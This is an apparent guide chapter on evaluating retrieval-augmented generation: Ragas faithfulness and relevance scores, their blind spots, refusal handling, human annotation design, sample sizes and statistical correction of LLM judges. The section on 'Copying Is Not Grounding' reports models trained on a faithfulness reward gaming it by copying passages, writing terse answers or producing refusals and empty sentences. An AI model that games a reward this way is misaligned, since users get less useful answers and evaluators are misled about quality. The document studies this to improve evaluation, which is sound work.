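Faithfulness is the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved passages support. Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, introduced a widely used version, now part of a software toolkit of the same name. It has three steps:

1. A language model reads the question and the answer, and turns each sentence of the answer into one or more short statements.
2. The model reads the passages and the statements, and gives each statement a brief explanation and a verdict of yes or no.
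3. The software computes the score:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{claims in the answer that the passages support}}{\text{all claims in the answer}}$$

Ragas' *Faithfulness* documentation page gives an example in which the source passage says that Albert Einstein was a German-born physicist, born on 14 March 1879. An answer that he was born in Germany on 20 March 1879 contains two claims. The passage supports the country but not the date, so the score is 0.5.

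In the original test of Ragas, ChatGPT answered questions about 50 Wikipedia pages, once with the page and once without it. People chose the more faithful answer in each pair, and Ragas's choice matched theirs 95% of the time. This was an easy test, because ChatGPT had written one answer in each pair without the page.

### What the check escapes

Suppose the maintenance assistant retrieves two passages from the manual for the coolant filter question, the page on the filter and the chapter on general safety. The table uses the same four answers and claim counts as before, and the numbers are again invented.

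| Answer | Claims | Supported by the reference | Supported by the passages | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: generic | 8 | 6 | 8 | 1.00 |
| B: short and right | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |
| C: detailed and right | 14 | 5 | 13 | 0.93 |
| D: one condition reversed | 10 | 9 | 9 | 0.90 |

C benefits most from the change, because the manual contains the valve numbers and the temperature limit that the reference lacks. B no longer loses points for being short or for writing *quarterly*. The reference's wording, length and omissions don't affect these scores, because the calculation doesn't use the reference.

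But A's score also rises, because its safety advice comes straight from the manual, and A now ties with B for first place. This score can't detect when an answer made of true, generic statements is unhelpful.

Generic claims also hide errors. Without its seven generic claims, D would score only 2/3. A system can therefore improve its score by adding safe sentences or leaving out specific ones it might get wrong.

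### What the check cannot see

An answer can leave out everything the question asked for and still score 1, because the formula counts only what the answer contains.

An answer can also be faithful to an incorrect passage, which is why the survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing* (2024) separates faithfulness from correctness. If the assistant retrieves the manual for an older machine with a twelve-month interval, "every twelve months" is fully faithful, because the faithfulness calculation doesn't compare the passage with the current manual.

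The check can also make the opposite error and reject a true statement because the retrieved passages don't contain it. Answer C's failed claim, that dust clogs a 25-micron mesh, might appear on a page that the system didn't retrieve. Searching the whole collection for each failed claim would show whether the system invented it or the retriever missed the page.

Sometimes the whole answer is of this kind. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) tested three commercial RAG systems on 1,000 short factual questions. The documents lacked the answers to 18 of the questions, so over three runs each system should have declined 54 times. One system answered 53 of those times, and 33 of its answers were correct. The facts evidently came from the underlying model's training. Whether such an answer should count as a failure depends on the project. It may be acceptable in a trivia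 assistant, but a plant with its own maintenance intervals can't rely on what a model learned about other plants.

### Answer relevance

Ragas has a separate score for whether an answer addresses the question. A language model reads the answer and writes several questions that it could be answering, three by default. An encoder converts these and the user's real question into embeddings, and the software averages the cosine similarities:

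$$\text{answer relevance} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos(\mathbf{g}_i, \mathbf{q})$$

Here **q** is the embedding of the real question and $\mathbf{g}_i$ that of the *i*-th generated one. The idea is that a good answer lets a reader reconstruct the question. In the example in Ragas' *Response Relevancy*, the user asks where France is and what its capital is. If the answer gives only the location, the three questions generated from it are about the location and not the capital, so they are less similar to the real question.

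The score doesn't measure whether the answer is true. A model would generate much the same questions from D whether the condition was *above* or *below*. The scale is also hard to interpret. In the documentation, a direct, correct answer to a question about the first Super Bowl gets 0.917, so 1 isn't a realistic target.

A specialist collection also narrows the range of scores by raising the lowest ones. From answer A, a model might generate "How should staff maintain equipment safely?" and two similar questions. If their similarities to the filter question were 0.78, 0.75 and 0.72, A would score the mean, 0.75, compared with perhaps 0.91 for B. A would score this high without answering the question at all, because everything in the collection is about maintenance. Scoring each answer against another question from the same manual would give the floor for this metric, as it does for ROUGE.

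Es and colleagues found that their relevance measure agreed with people 78% of the time, well below the figure for faithfulness. They produced the less relevant answers by telling ChatGPT to answer incompletely, and they attribute the lower agreement to subtle differences between the answers.

### Context recall brings the reference back

Developers often report a third Ragas score, context recall, beside the other two. It measures the retriever, and it might seem just as independent of the reference. But the software has to know what the retriever should have found, and Ragas' *Context Recall*, like RAGChecker's claim recall, takes this from the reference answer:

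$$\text{context recall} = \frac{\text{reference claims that the retrieved passages support}}{\text{all reference claims}}$$

Seven of the ten claims in the filter reference are generic. A retriever that returns only the safety chapter scores 0.70, because the chapter supports those seven claims. A retriever that returns only the page on the filter scores 0.30, although that page supports the other three claims, which are all the question needs. A developer who tuned retrieval on this score would choose the wrong retriever. Counting only the three required claims gives the first retriever 0/3 and the second 3/3.

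The model that checks the claims may also fill gaps from its own knowledge. In the documentation's example, the reference says that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and the only retrieved passage says that Paris is the capital of France. The score is 1.0, even though the passage doesn't mention the tower.

Ragas offers a version that does not use the reference answer. An annotator marks the relevant passages for each question, and the software compares their identifiers with those of the retrieved passages. Marking takes time, and the annotator has to leave out passages that support only the boilerplate.

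### Why an answer written without passages scored 0.978

*Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Bal and Puhan, 2026) compared five ways of retrieving passages for 250 biomedical questions. GPT-4o-mini wrote and judged all the answers. As a check, it also answered the questions without any passages.

| Condition | Faithfulness | Answer relevance |
|---|---|---|
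| Five retrieval methods | 0.893–0.902 | 0.658–0.701 |
| No passages | 0.978 | 0.287 |

The answers that had no source passages got the highest faithfulness score because of how DeepEval, the toolkit used, defines faithfulness. According to DeepEval's *Faithfulness* page, a claim passes if it doesn't contradict any fact in the passages, so without passages every claim passes. Ragas checks whether the passages support a claim, so it should fail most of these answers. The two definitions share a name and a formula, so a reader who sees only "faithfulness: 0.98" can't tell which one produced it. DeepEval's page is also inconsistent, since its FAQ says that a true claim missing from the passages counts as unfaithful.

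The difference matters for boilerplate because, under DeepEval's rule, answer A would get full marks even if the passages contained no safety advice. Bal and Puhan similarly describe the answers written without passages as plausible, generically biomedical text that missed the specific question. They conclude that faithfulness has to be read alongside relevance, which did identify these answers.

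Faithfulness scores also differed by less than 0.01 across the five retrieval methods, even though the share of retrieved passages that were relevant ranged from 0.67 to 0.85. The model may have kept to whatever passages it received, which is good behaviour, but it means faithfulness is little help in choosing a retriever.

### Refusals can score very high or very low

A system that declines to answer can't invent anything. In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) inserted made-up facts into long texts based on Balzac's novels and questioned four models about them. In half of the runs, they added a strict instruction to say when the text didn't mention something, ending with "Don't make it up." Their faithfulness score measures whether a model avoids fabrication. An LLM judge graded it against an answer key, so it differs from the Ragas faithfulness score, which is the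 share of claims that are supported.

With the instruction, ChatGPT-5-mini's faithfulness rose from 74.1% to 89.8%, but the share of stated facts that it reported correctly fell from 96.4% to 90.3%. When the text filled the model's whole context window, that share fell from 89% to 72%. In one test with the facts clustered near the middle of the text, the model found none of them but still scored 100% on faithfulness. The researchers call this "Faithfulness Masking". The instruction doesn't always cause such a drop in the share of facts reported. DeepSeek-V3.2's faithfulness rose from 86.7% to 91.2%, and it still reported 98.7% of the facts.

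Ragas can also mark down answers that make no unsupported claims. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026), a small pilot from November, gave models three-part questions and reference material that often covered only some of the parts. The right response was to answer the covered parts and say nothing definite about the rest. Mohammadi labelled a sample of answers by hand and scored 20 of them with Ragas. All 20 scored below 1, including the five that Mohammadi had judged free of unsupported claims. Ragas had counted advice, arithmetic on figures in the material, and statements such as "I don't have that information" as unsupported. No cut-off score separated the good answers from the bad ones.

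One person wrote the cases and labelled the answers, so the pilot can't give a reliable error rate, but the cause of the errors is clear. "I don't have that information" is a statement about the system, and no passage about visas or tuition fees will support it, so it counts as unsupported if the claim extractor includes it. If the extractor skips such sentences, a pure refusal has no claims, the formula becomes 0/0, and the software has to decide what to report. The same honest refusal might get 0, 1 or no score, depending on the tool.

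Mohammadi also found that models told to stay within the material seldom added new facts, but sometimes made its claims stronger. For example, "most programmes require 6.5" became "the score needed is 6.5". In maintenance or law, the dropped word may be the condition that matters. This kind of error is hard for any checker to catch. One LLM judge found unsupported additions in 2% of the covered parts of Claude Haiku 4.5's answers, while a stronger judge found them in 17% of the same parts.

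### What models learn when faithfulness is the target

The weaknesses of a score become clearer when a system optimises it. In *Copying Is Not Grounding* (October 2026), Pham, Vu and colleagues trained language models with a reward equal to the share of an answer's sentences that the passages support. The table shows results for one model, Qwen3.5-9B, on ASQA's ambiguous questions. A sentence counts as empty if the question alone supports it, as with "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song.

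| Training | Faithfulness reward (%) | Words copied from passages (%) | Answer length (words) | Empty sentences (%) | Refusals (%) | Exact match (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8 | 73.5 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| Faithfulness only | 98.9 | 72.8 | 13.7 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| With a penalty for drifting from the original model | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60.0 | 28.5 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| With a penalty for copying | 92.0 | 11.8 | 36.9 | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.2 |

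Training on faithfulness alone brought the reward close to its maximum, but the model achieved this by copying phrases from the passages and writing very little. Copying raises the reward because passages nearly always support their own sentences. Before training, the checker rejected sentences in the model's own words 3.7 times as often as copied ones. When the researchers penalised copying, the model produced refusals and empty sentences instead.

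The last column compares the answers with ASQA's short reference answers, which work much like required claims. Scores in this column fell for all three trained versions while faithfulness rose, so without the column, all three would have looked like improvements.

The researchers' training method rewards only sentences that the model wrote in its own words, that say more than the question and that the passages support. Across four models and five datasets, it typically raised the number of supported sentences in the model's own words by 46%, and two LLM judges rated the trained models' answers about as highly as the untrained models'. The trained models also refused less often, even when the passages didn't contain the answer and a refusal would have been better.

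Few people who evaluate a RAG system retrain the language model, but a developer who tries thirty prompts and keeps the one with the highest faithfulness score is also optimising for that score, only more slowly. The developer may end up with a terse or evasive assistant.

Pham and colleagues' test for empty sentences is easy to add because it runs the same checker with the question in place of the passages. It would flag "The coolant filter needs replacing at certain times" but not "Staff should wear protective equipment", which the question doesn't imply. Counting how many other answers contain the same claim works better for that kind of boilerplate.

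### A case from AI policy

In *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers*, Mathur, Rittner and colleagues (2026) evaluated answers for relevance, accuracy and faithfulness on AGORA, a specialist collection of 947 laws, standards and other policy documents about AI. Curators had divided the documents into 7,893 segments. The system retrieves 20 segments for each question and passes them to Mistral-7B, a small language model.

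The researchers tried to improve the retriever by retraining it on questions with hand-labelled passages, and Mistral by retraining it on pairs of answers in which people had marked the better one. They then tested the combinations on 300 questions, with GPT-5.4, a much larger model, for comparison.

| System | Answer relevance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral without documents | 0.733 | 0.581 |
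| Original retriever, original Mistral | 0.746 | 0.605 |
| Retrained retriever, original Mistral | 0.744 | 0.580 |
| Original retriever, retrained Mistral | 0.747 | 0.601 |
| Retrained retriever, retrained Mistral | 0.700 | 0.559 |
| GPT-5.4 without web search | 0.744 | 0.777 |

Relevance scores hardly vary across the six systems. GPT-5.4 and the original Mistral with the retrained retriever both get 0.744, although their accuracy differs by almost 0.20. Mistral without any documents scores only 0.011 lower. The relevance score seems to measure mostly whether an answer is about the subject of the question, and all six systems' answers were.

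The differences in accuracy among the five Mistral versions could be chance, since the margin of error with 300 questions is about five percentage points. GPT-5.4's lead is far too large to be chance, and the researchers attribute it mainly to the model's size and training.

#### Better retrieval scores, no better answers

On a separate set of 50 questions, retraining moved the first relevant passage higher in the list. The mean reciprocal rank, which averages one divided by that passage's position, rose from 0.64 to as much as 0.75. But the share of all relevant passages in the top 20 fell from 0.59 to about 0.5. Since Mistral reads all 20, this fall may partly explain why the answers didn't improve. The comparison somewhat favours the original retriever, because the researchers used it to find the passages they labelled.

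#### What the faithfulness score adds

The retrained Mistral scored 0.80 for faithfulness and the original scored 0.78. Mathur and colleagues call this a modest improvement, but the evidence for it is weak. They measured it on 208 different questions, which a language model had generated from longer documents, and they used the original Mistral as the judge. If the scores had a standard deviation of 0.25 across answers, a difference of 0.02 would be within the normal variation between two samples of that size. The two versions also had practically the same accuracy with the original retriever. The study has no faithfulness score for GPT-5.4, so it can't show whether the most accurate system was also the most faithful.

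#### Where the reference answers came from

According to the study's appendix, the researchers made the 300 reference answers from factual statements in the AI Policy Corner, a series of articles on the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's blog, and wrote questions that those statements answer. They did this partly by hand and partly with language models, assisted by policy experts who had helped write the articles.

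They describe the answers as factually accurate and don't describe them as long or generic. Writing the question to fit the statement should also prevent the worst mismatch, a narrow question with a general commentary as its answer. The low accuracy scores are therefore not evidence that good answers scored badly because the references were generic.

The researchers do report one fault, in coverage. Because the statements came from recent commentary, some questions are about policies that AGORA doesn't contain. One is about which section of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 creates AI research institutes. The collection had only earlier years' acts, and the original Mistral sometimes presented their contents as the 2026 law. Another is about the public sector's role in AI adoption in South Korea. The retriever returned documents from the United States, Singapore, China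 and Australia, and the model described their policies as South Korea's.

A careful faithfulness check should reject a claim that names the wrong year or country. It would miss the error if the answer said only that "the act establishes research institutes", or if the extractor dropped the country when it split the sentence. An answer that correctly described last year's act would be fully faithful but wrong for this question. The researchers say better retrieval sometimes led to more confident errors of this kind, but they give examples rather than a rate.

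#### What the experts found

A policy researcher with expertise in Turkey and the EU reviewed three of the system's answers in writing, and other experts made similar comments at a workshop. The first answer said that the EU's AI Act and Turkey's national AI strategy both sort systems into tiers of risk, but later said that the Turkish strategy doesn't explicitly mention such tiers. The reviewer also noted that the answer didn't list the Act's four categories, as a specific answer would have.

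The reviewer liked the second answer overall but thought it missed the main point, that the Turkish strategy doesn't mention any harms from AI. The answer also included a sentence that would fit almost any question in the collection, that priorities may vary with a country's needs and circumstances. The reviewer liked the third answer best. It recommended ways to bring the strategy closer to international standards without naming any of them.

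Three answers are too few to estimate how common these faults are. But most of the faults are omissions or vagueness, which faithfulness doesn't measure. Only the contradiction about risk tiers is a false statement that a claim check could catch.

### The measure that faithfulness needs beside it

Evaluators should report faithfulness together with required recall. In the filter example, A and B both have a faithfulness of 1.00, but A has a required recall of 0 and B has 1.00. Required recall also detects the answer from the older manual, if whoever wrote the required claims used the current one. Faithfulness detects invented details in a long answer, which required recall does not measure.

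Evaluators usually pair faithfulness with answer relevance because it needs no reference answer, and it is much better than nothing. It exposed the biomedical answers written without passages. It can also catch plain refusals. NomaDamas' *Response Relevancy* describes a reimplementation of the Ragas score that sets the result to 0 if the model flags the answer as noncommittal. But answer relevance can't distinguish a right interval from a wrong one, and in the AI policy study it hardly separated systems whose accuracy differed widely. The weak correlation between faithfulness metrics and human ratings at Orange is another reason to include a measure that compares the answer with what it should be.

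Recall over the whole reference is unsuitable as that measure because it would again count the boilerplate that the check against the passages had excluded. The list of required claims can also replace the full reference in context recall, so an evaluator needs to write the list only once.

The two scores shouldn't be averaged. A would get 0.50 with no useful content, and D would get 0.78 even though an operator who followed it would throw away clean filters. It is safer to count an answer as correct only if it includes every required claim and contradicts none, and to report faithfulness separately for correct and incorrect answers.

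Evaluators should count refusals separately and split them by whether the documents contain the answer. In a test of three systems by do Rosario and colleagues, who work for the company behind one of them, all three were right 97 to 98% of the time when they answered, but the share of questions they declined ranged from 0.2% to 11.1%. A refusal is correct if the documents don't contain the answer and a missed answer if they do, so readers can't tell a cautious system from one with a poor retriever by looking at a single refusal rate.

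## What can human annotators settle, and how many judgements are needed?

Developers trust most of the checks described so far, such as an LLM judge or a claim score, because they agree with human graders. But graders disagree with each other, and a generic reference can mislead them too. Few projects can afford to have people grade every answer, so it matters what the graders have to decide and how many answers they grade.

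### What experts look for in a long answer

For the 2023 preference test described earlier, Xu and colleagues hired experts in biology, physics, chemistry, economics, law, technology and history through the freelancing site Upwork. The experts chose the better of two answers and explained each choice in a paragraph. They made 260 judgements on 140 pairs of answers, at $3.25 per judgement, or $845 in total. Each question took 15 to 30 minutes, so they earned $6.50 to $13 an hour. A company that needs its own engineers or lawyers as graders will pay far more.

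Four of the fields had two or three experts each. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (which has the same scale as Cohen's), was 0.40 in economics, 0.50 in physics, 0.52 in biology and 0.65 in history. Each figure comes from only 20 pairs, so the differences between fields mean little.

The explanations are more informative. Xu and colleagues compared 50 from experts with 50 from the crowd workers who had judged answers for WebGPT. Experts mentioned factuality 36 times and crowd workers 20 times. Completeness was a deciding factor in 12 of the experts' explanations and 6 of the crowd workers'. The crowd workers relied more on brevity and specific detail. In both groups, ease of understanding decided more choices than anything else. The groups judged different answers, and the experts wrote about three times as much, which gave them more room to mention factuality. The pattern is still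 plausible, because noticing what an answer leaves out takes more knowledge of the field than noticing that it is short or detailed.

A crowd worker who values specific detail would probably reject answer A, the page of generic maintenance advice, but could easily accept answer D, which is detailed but reverses the pressure condition. Recognising the error in D takes an expert or someone who checks the manual.

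Using a statistical model, Jahan and colleagues also found that coherence and completeness had the most influence on which answer people prefer. Judging coherence does not help identify boilerplate, which usually reads smoothly.

### Narrow questions get more agreement

Overall judgements of long texts are slow and unreliable. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) paid five experts an average of $31 an hour to rank research reports from AI systems, three at a time. Each ranking took 45 to 50 minutes, so having two experts rank the reports for all 200 questions would cost nearly $10,000. Two experts ranked each set, and they agreed on 55% of the pairs of reports.

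People agree more when they have less to weigh up. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), annotators with PhD-level training made 3,695 decisions about whether 12 reports met individual criteria. In *ragR*, Rehman, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked two people whether retrieved passages supported single statements from an answer. The writing experts in *RAVEL* (2026), who scored nine machine-written texts for $10, fall between these two groups.

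| Study | What people decided | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Which of two answers is better | Fleiss' kappa 0.40–0.65 |
| Hwang and colleagues | How three reports rank | 55% of pairs |
| *RAVEL* | What score a text deserves | Cohen's kappa 0.71 |
| *DRBench Pro* | Whether a report meets one criterion | Cohen's kappa 0.84 |
| Rehman and colleagues | Whether passages support one statement | 95–96% of statements |

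The measures and materials differ, so the table shows only a tendency. Hwang and colleagues offer a better comparison, because the same experts both ranked reports and rated separate qualities. An LLM judge's score for coverage agreed with the experts' overall rankings on 25% of pairs, but with their separate ratings of coverage on 58%. With the rankings alone, the coverage score would have looked useless. Ranking and rating each set of three reports took 90 minutes.

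Narrow questions also have a drawback, since they can leave out relevance. For example, two annotators can agree perfectly that the manual tells staff to wear protective equipment without considering whether the user asked about it.

### How a generic reference misleads people

Graders who use the reference as a checklist reproduce its faults. If a conscientious annotator is told to rate how well each answer matches the filter reference, they will credit answer A for six generic claims and mark down answer B, which is short and correct, for omitting seven. A second annotator will do the same, so their agreement will be high even though both ranked the useless answer first.

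None of the studies described here graded the same answers with and without a padded reference, so the size of this effect in people is unknown. To measure it locally, a developer can give one group of colleagues the full reference and another only the required claims, have both grade the same 20 answers, and compare the grades.

What annotators can settle depends on what they see.

| Material shown | What it lets people judge | Main risk |
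|---|---|---|
| Full reference answer | Whether the answer contains what the reference's writer included | Credit for generalities, penalties for correct additions |
| Source passages | Whether the documents support each claim | Full marks for true statements that don't help |
| Neither | Whether the answer is clear and, for an expert, plausible | Missing a local rule that differs from common practice |

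Giving annotators passages makes their grading more consistent but limits what it covers. The WebGPT crowd workers had evidence documents, but Xu and colleagues point out that these covered only part of each answer. Rehman and colleagues told their annotators to judge support using only the displayed passages, regardless of whether a statement was true. Those annotators also gave the top relevance rating to all 60 answers about anatomy and social media policy, so these ratings can't help a developer choose between systems.

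Experts who see neither the reference nor the passages can notice when both are wrong or incomplete. But they may reject a correct local rule, such as the three-week filter interval, just as an LLM judge that relies on general knowledge might.

Sumit and colleagues combined two of these approaches. Their annotators could see the reference but had to treat the text of the novel as the only evidence. They divided the question into parts, and the share of parts answered set the highest possible score on a ten-point scale:

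$$\text{ceiling} = 2 + 8 \times \frac{\text{parts answered}}{\text{parts asked}}$$

They then deducted points for errors, vagueness and padding, and gave no credit for length. If the three required claims are the parts of the filter question, A can score at most 2 and B can score 10. If a wrong part counts as unanswered, D can score at most 7.3, and losing one point for the error leaves it with about 6.3, which is "fair" on the scale. The score alone still doesn't show that the condition was reversed.

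### An annotation design

When references are long and generic, it is safest to give annotators the list of required claims and the source documents, but not the original reference. They then judge each answer on three separate questions.

| Question | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness: does it contradict the documents? | no | no | no | yes |
| Completeness: how many required claims does it state? | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
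| Support: how many of its claims do the passages support? | 8 of 8 | 3 of 3 | 13 of 14 | 9 of 10 |

Only answers B and C pass under the earlier rule, because they include every required claim and contain no contradictions. The support figures show whether a passing answer contains anything to check.

#### A written scale with examples

People interpret definitions such as "mostly complete" differently, so each rating level needs an example from the collection. The examples should include a fluent generic answer that fails and a short answer that passes. The instructions should also cover predictable hard cases. For example, Rehman and colleagues told annotators to mark a compound statement in the reference as unsupported if any important part of it lacked support. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 284 papers that used people to evaluate long texts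 and found that only about half described the guidelines the annotators received.

#### Two annotators on a shared subset

With 150 answers and two annotators, both can grade the same 50 and then split the other 100. That takes 200 judgements instead of 300. If they agree on 45 of the shared 50, the true rate of agreement is probably between 79% and 96%. They should grade the shared answers first and independently, so that the evaluator can fix unclear instructions before they grade the rest.

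Kappa can mislead when nearly every answer gets the same label. In one of Rehman's tests, the annotators disagreed on one statement out of 30, but kappa was 0 because one of them had marked every statement as supported. *MARCH* (2025), a benchmark of ambiguous questions, reports a kappa of −0.006 with 98.9% agreement. It is best to report both kappa and percentage agreement, along with the number of answers in each category.

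In *DRBench Pro*, a third annotator settled disagreements. Evaluators should also keep the original labels, because the settled labels don't show how often annotators disagreed.

#### Blind order

Annotators shouldn't know which system wrote an answer or what the LLM judge's verdict was. Hwang and colleagues showed experts the judge's reasoning when its relevance judgements differed from theirs. Experts working near their own field switched to the judge's verdict more often than those grading answers to questions they had written on their own specialties.

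Shuffling the answers and removing logos and other obvious clues also helps. But heavier reformatting can change the result. Hwang and colleagues put all reports into one format, and suspect that this is partly why experts ranked one product, Elicit, lower than the judge did.

The same person should grade every system's answer to a given question. Sumit's two most lenient annotators gave an average of 7.7 out of 10, while a panel of English specialists gave the same answers 4.7. If the lenient annotators had graded one system and the panel another, the difference between graders would have looked like a difference between systems. The graders agreed poorly on exact scores (Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that is 0 at chance, was 0.22), but they ranked the answers similarly. Averaging four scores gave a fairly reliable ranking.

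#### Correct answers that go beyond the reference

Annotators need a rule for statements that aren't among the required claims, such as answer C's valve numbers. They look for each one in the documents. A supported statement isn't penalized, a contradicted one counts as an error, and one they can't find is marked unsupported rather than wrong. If an answer reveals a missing required claim, the evaluator adds it to the list and has all systems' answers to that question graded again. Otherwise, only the system that exposed the gap would benefit.

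### How many answers to grade

Researchers rarely calculate how many judgements they need. Among the papers reviewed by Mei and colleagues that gave these details, the medians were 170 items and three annotators. Researchers had not worked out beforehand, in any of the 284 papers, how many items they would need to detect a difference of a given size.

For a correlation between a metric and human ratings, the usual method converts *r* to a scale on which its error is roughly normal:

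$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r} \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

With 96 items and a correlation of 0.50, *z* is 0.549 and its standard error is 1/√93, or 0.104. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives 0.346 to 0.753, and converting back to correlations gives the 95% interval mentioned earlier, 0.33 to 0.64. A metric with a measured correlation of 0.60 on the same items might therefore be no better. Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many items.

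The table gives margins for three common purposes. The middle column assumes that two systems answered the same questions, and that only the first was right on 20% of them and only the second on 10%.

| Questions graded | Pass rate of 60% | Lead of 10 points over another system | Correlation of 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.6 points | ±10.6 points | 0.34 to 0.63 |
| 200 | ±6.8 points | ±7.5 points | 0.39 to 0.60 |
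| 400 | ±4.8 points | ±5.3 points | 0.42 to 0.57 |

A ten-point lead could still be due to chance with 100 questions, but probably isn't with 200. These figures treat each question as a separate piece of evidence, so three answers to one question don't count as three questions. Grading the same answer twice doesn't add a question either, which is another reason to limit double grading to a subset.

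The cost depends mostly on who grades. If grading an answer takes five minutes, 300 answers take 25 hours. That would cost $775 at the rate Hwang and colleagues paid, but $12,500 at $500 an hour, the top rate for oncologists that *Metric Match* (2026) cites from earlier work.

### Correcting an LLM judge with human labels

An LLM judge can grade thousands of answers, but with a systematic error. A small set of human labels can estimate that error, and the evaluator can subtract it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) call this approach *Prediction-Powered Inference*. The judge grades a large set of *N* answers, and both the judge and people grade a separate, smaller set of *n*. With *f* for the judge's grade and *y* for the human one (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail), the corrected pass rate is

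$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(f_j - y_j)$$

Suppose an automated judge passes 70% of 1,000 answers. On another 100 answers, which human annotators also grade, the judge passes 72 and the annotators pass 60, so the judge's pass rate is 12 percentage points too high. Subtracting this from 70% gives a corrected rate of 58%.

#### The error margin

The 95% margin is

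$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-y}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

where $\sigma^2_{f-y}$ is the variance of the differences between the judge's grades and the human ones, and $\sigma^2_f$ is the variance of the judge's grades. The totals of 72 and 60 don't determine the margin, because errors in opposite directions cancel in the totals but still add uncertainty. If the judge passed 16 answers that people failed and failed 4 that people passed, the variance of the differences is 0.20 − 0.12², or 0.186. The margin is then 1.96 × √(0.186/100 + 0.21/1,000), or 0.089, so the true rate probably lies between 0.49 and 0.67.

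The 100 human labels alone would have given an estimate of 0.60 ± 0.096, so the judge's 1,000 extra verdicts narrowed the margin by less than one percentage point.

A refinement gives the judge only as much influence as its accuracy justifies. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, set out the version for pass-or-fail grades:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar{y} + \lambda\,(\bar{f}_N - \bar{f}_n)$$

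Here $\bar{y}$ is the human pass rate, and $\bar{f}_N$ and $\bar{f}_n$ are the judge's pass rates on the large and small sets. A weight λ of 1 gives the simple correction, and a weight of 0 leaves the judge out. In the example, the best weight is about 0.58, which gives an estimate of 0.59 ± 0.08. The table compares three judges with the same totals but different errors on the 100 labelled answers.

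| Wrong passes / wrong fails | Human labels only | Simple correction | Weighted correction | Squared correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 / 0 | ±9.6 points | ±7.0 | ±6.6 | 0.58 |
| 16 / 4 | ±9.6 points | ±8.9 | ±8.0 | 0.34 |
| 22 / 10 | ±9.6 points | ±11.2 | ±9.2 | 0.10 |

With the third judge, the simple correction is less precise than ignoring the judge. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends using a judge only if the squared correlation is at least 0.4, and considers a judge below 0.2 too poor to use.

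An older method, the Rogan–Gladen correction, uses the judge's pass rates on answers that people passed and on answers that people failed. It gives 0.56 with the second judge. Chen and colleagues proved that, for large samples, its margin is wider than that of prediction-powered inference.

#### High agreement doesn't make raw scores safe

The first judge agrees with people on 88% of answers, and its Cohen's kappa is 0.74, which researchers usually call substantial. It still overstates the pass rate by 12 points, because all its errors are answers that it passes and people fail. If it makes these errors on boilerplate but not on concise answers, it will also score a system that writes boilerplate above an equally good system that writes concisely. Arawjo shows that a real judge with "substantial agreement" could produce a highly significant but false finding in this way. In Arawjo's simulations,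 the risk of false findings on numeric scores was highest when agreement was almost perfect, probably because a consistent judge has little random error, so even a small bias can be statistically significant.

#### The assumptions

The method assumes nothing about the judge's accuracy, but it does assume that the labelled answers are a random sample of the answers whose scores it will correct. Labelling only answers that look doubtful breaks this assumption, and so does using labels for one system's answers to correct the scores of another system that writes more boilerplate.

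*ARES* (Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues, 2023) used one set of 300 labels to correct scores for nine artificial RAG systems, made by mixing right and wrong examples in different proportions. Real systems can also differ in style, so it is safer to label a sample from each.

The judge and its prompt must also be independent of the labelled answers. An evaluator who rewrites the prompt until the judge agrees with the 100 human labels needs new labels for the correction. *ARES* does not fully follow this rule because it also used the human labels to decide when to stop training its judges, but the effect is probably small.

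The labelled set must also be large enough for the normal approximation behind the margin to hold. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested sets of 25 to 400 labels and found that they needed at least 150. With real RAG systems, their 95% intervals averaged 7.4 points wide for the relevance of the retrieved passage and 6.1 for the relevance of the answer. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 labels, but that is a minimum, not a target. For small sets, *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) suggests bootstrapping, the repeated random redraws described earlier, but in Arawjo's simulations bootstrap intervals were unreliable for small evaluations.

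For generic references, the most important limitation is that the method treats human labels as the truth. If annotators passed answer A because it matched the reference's safety advice, the correction moves the judge's score towards their mistake, and the narrow margin of error makes the corrected score look reliable.

### What more judgements won't settle

Annotators who understand the instructions and read carefully can still disagree about what matters, and Xu and colleagues don't regard this as a failure by either expert. Hwang and colleagues compared each expert's rankings with that expert's separate ratings. They found that one expert's rankings mostly followed relevance and coverage, while another's depended more on whether citations supported the claims. Adding experts would give a more precise average of these preferences, but it wouldn't settle whether a maintenance assistant must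 mention form M12. The person responsible for the assistant has to decide that before grading starts. If experts still disagree, the evaluator can report results with and without the claim about the form.

Fatigue is a practical limit on human grading. A grader who has read forty versions of the same safety advice may start to skim and miss a reversed condition in the middle of a 200-word answer. *LLMEval-Fair* (2025), a large test of language models, spread each expert's annotation work over 30 to 60 days to reduce errors from tiredness. The 38 experts cost $48,700 in total.

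None of these studies measured how accuracy changed over a working day. An evaluator can test this by repeating ten answers from the first session in a later one, without marking them as repeats. If the grades for those answers have changed, the annotators need shorter sessions, and someone should recheck the later grades.
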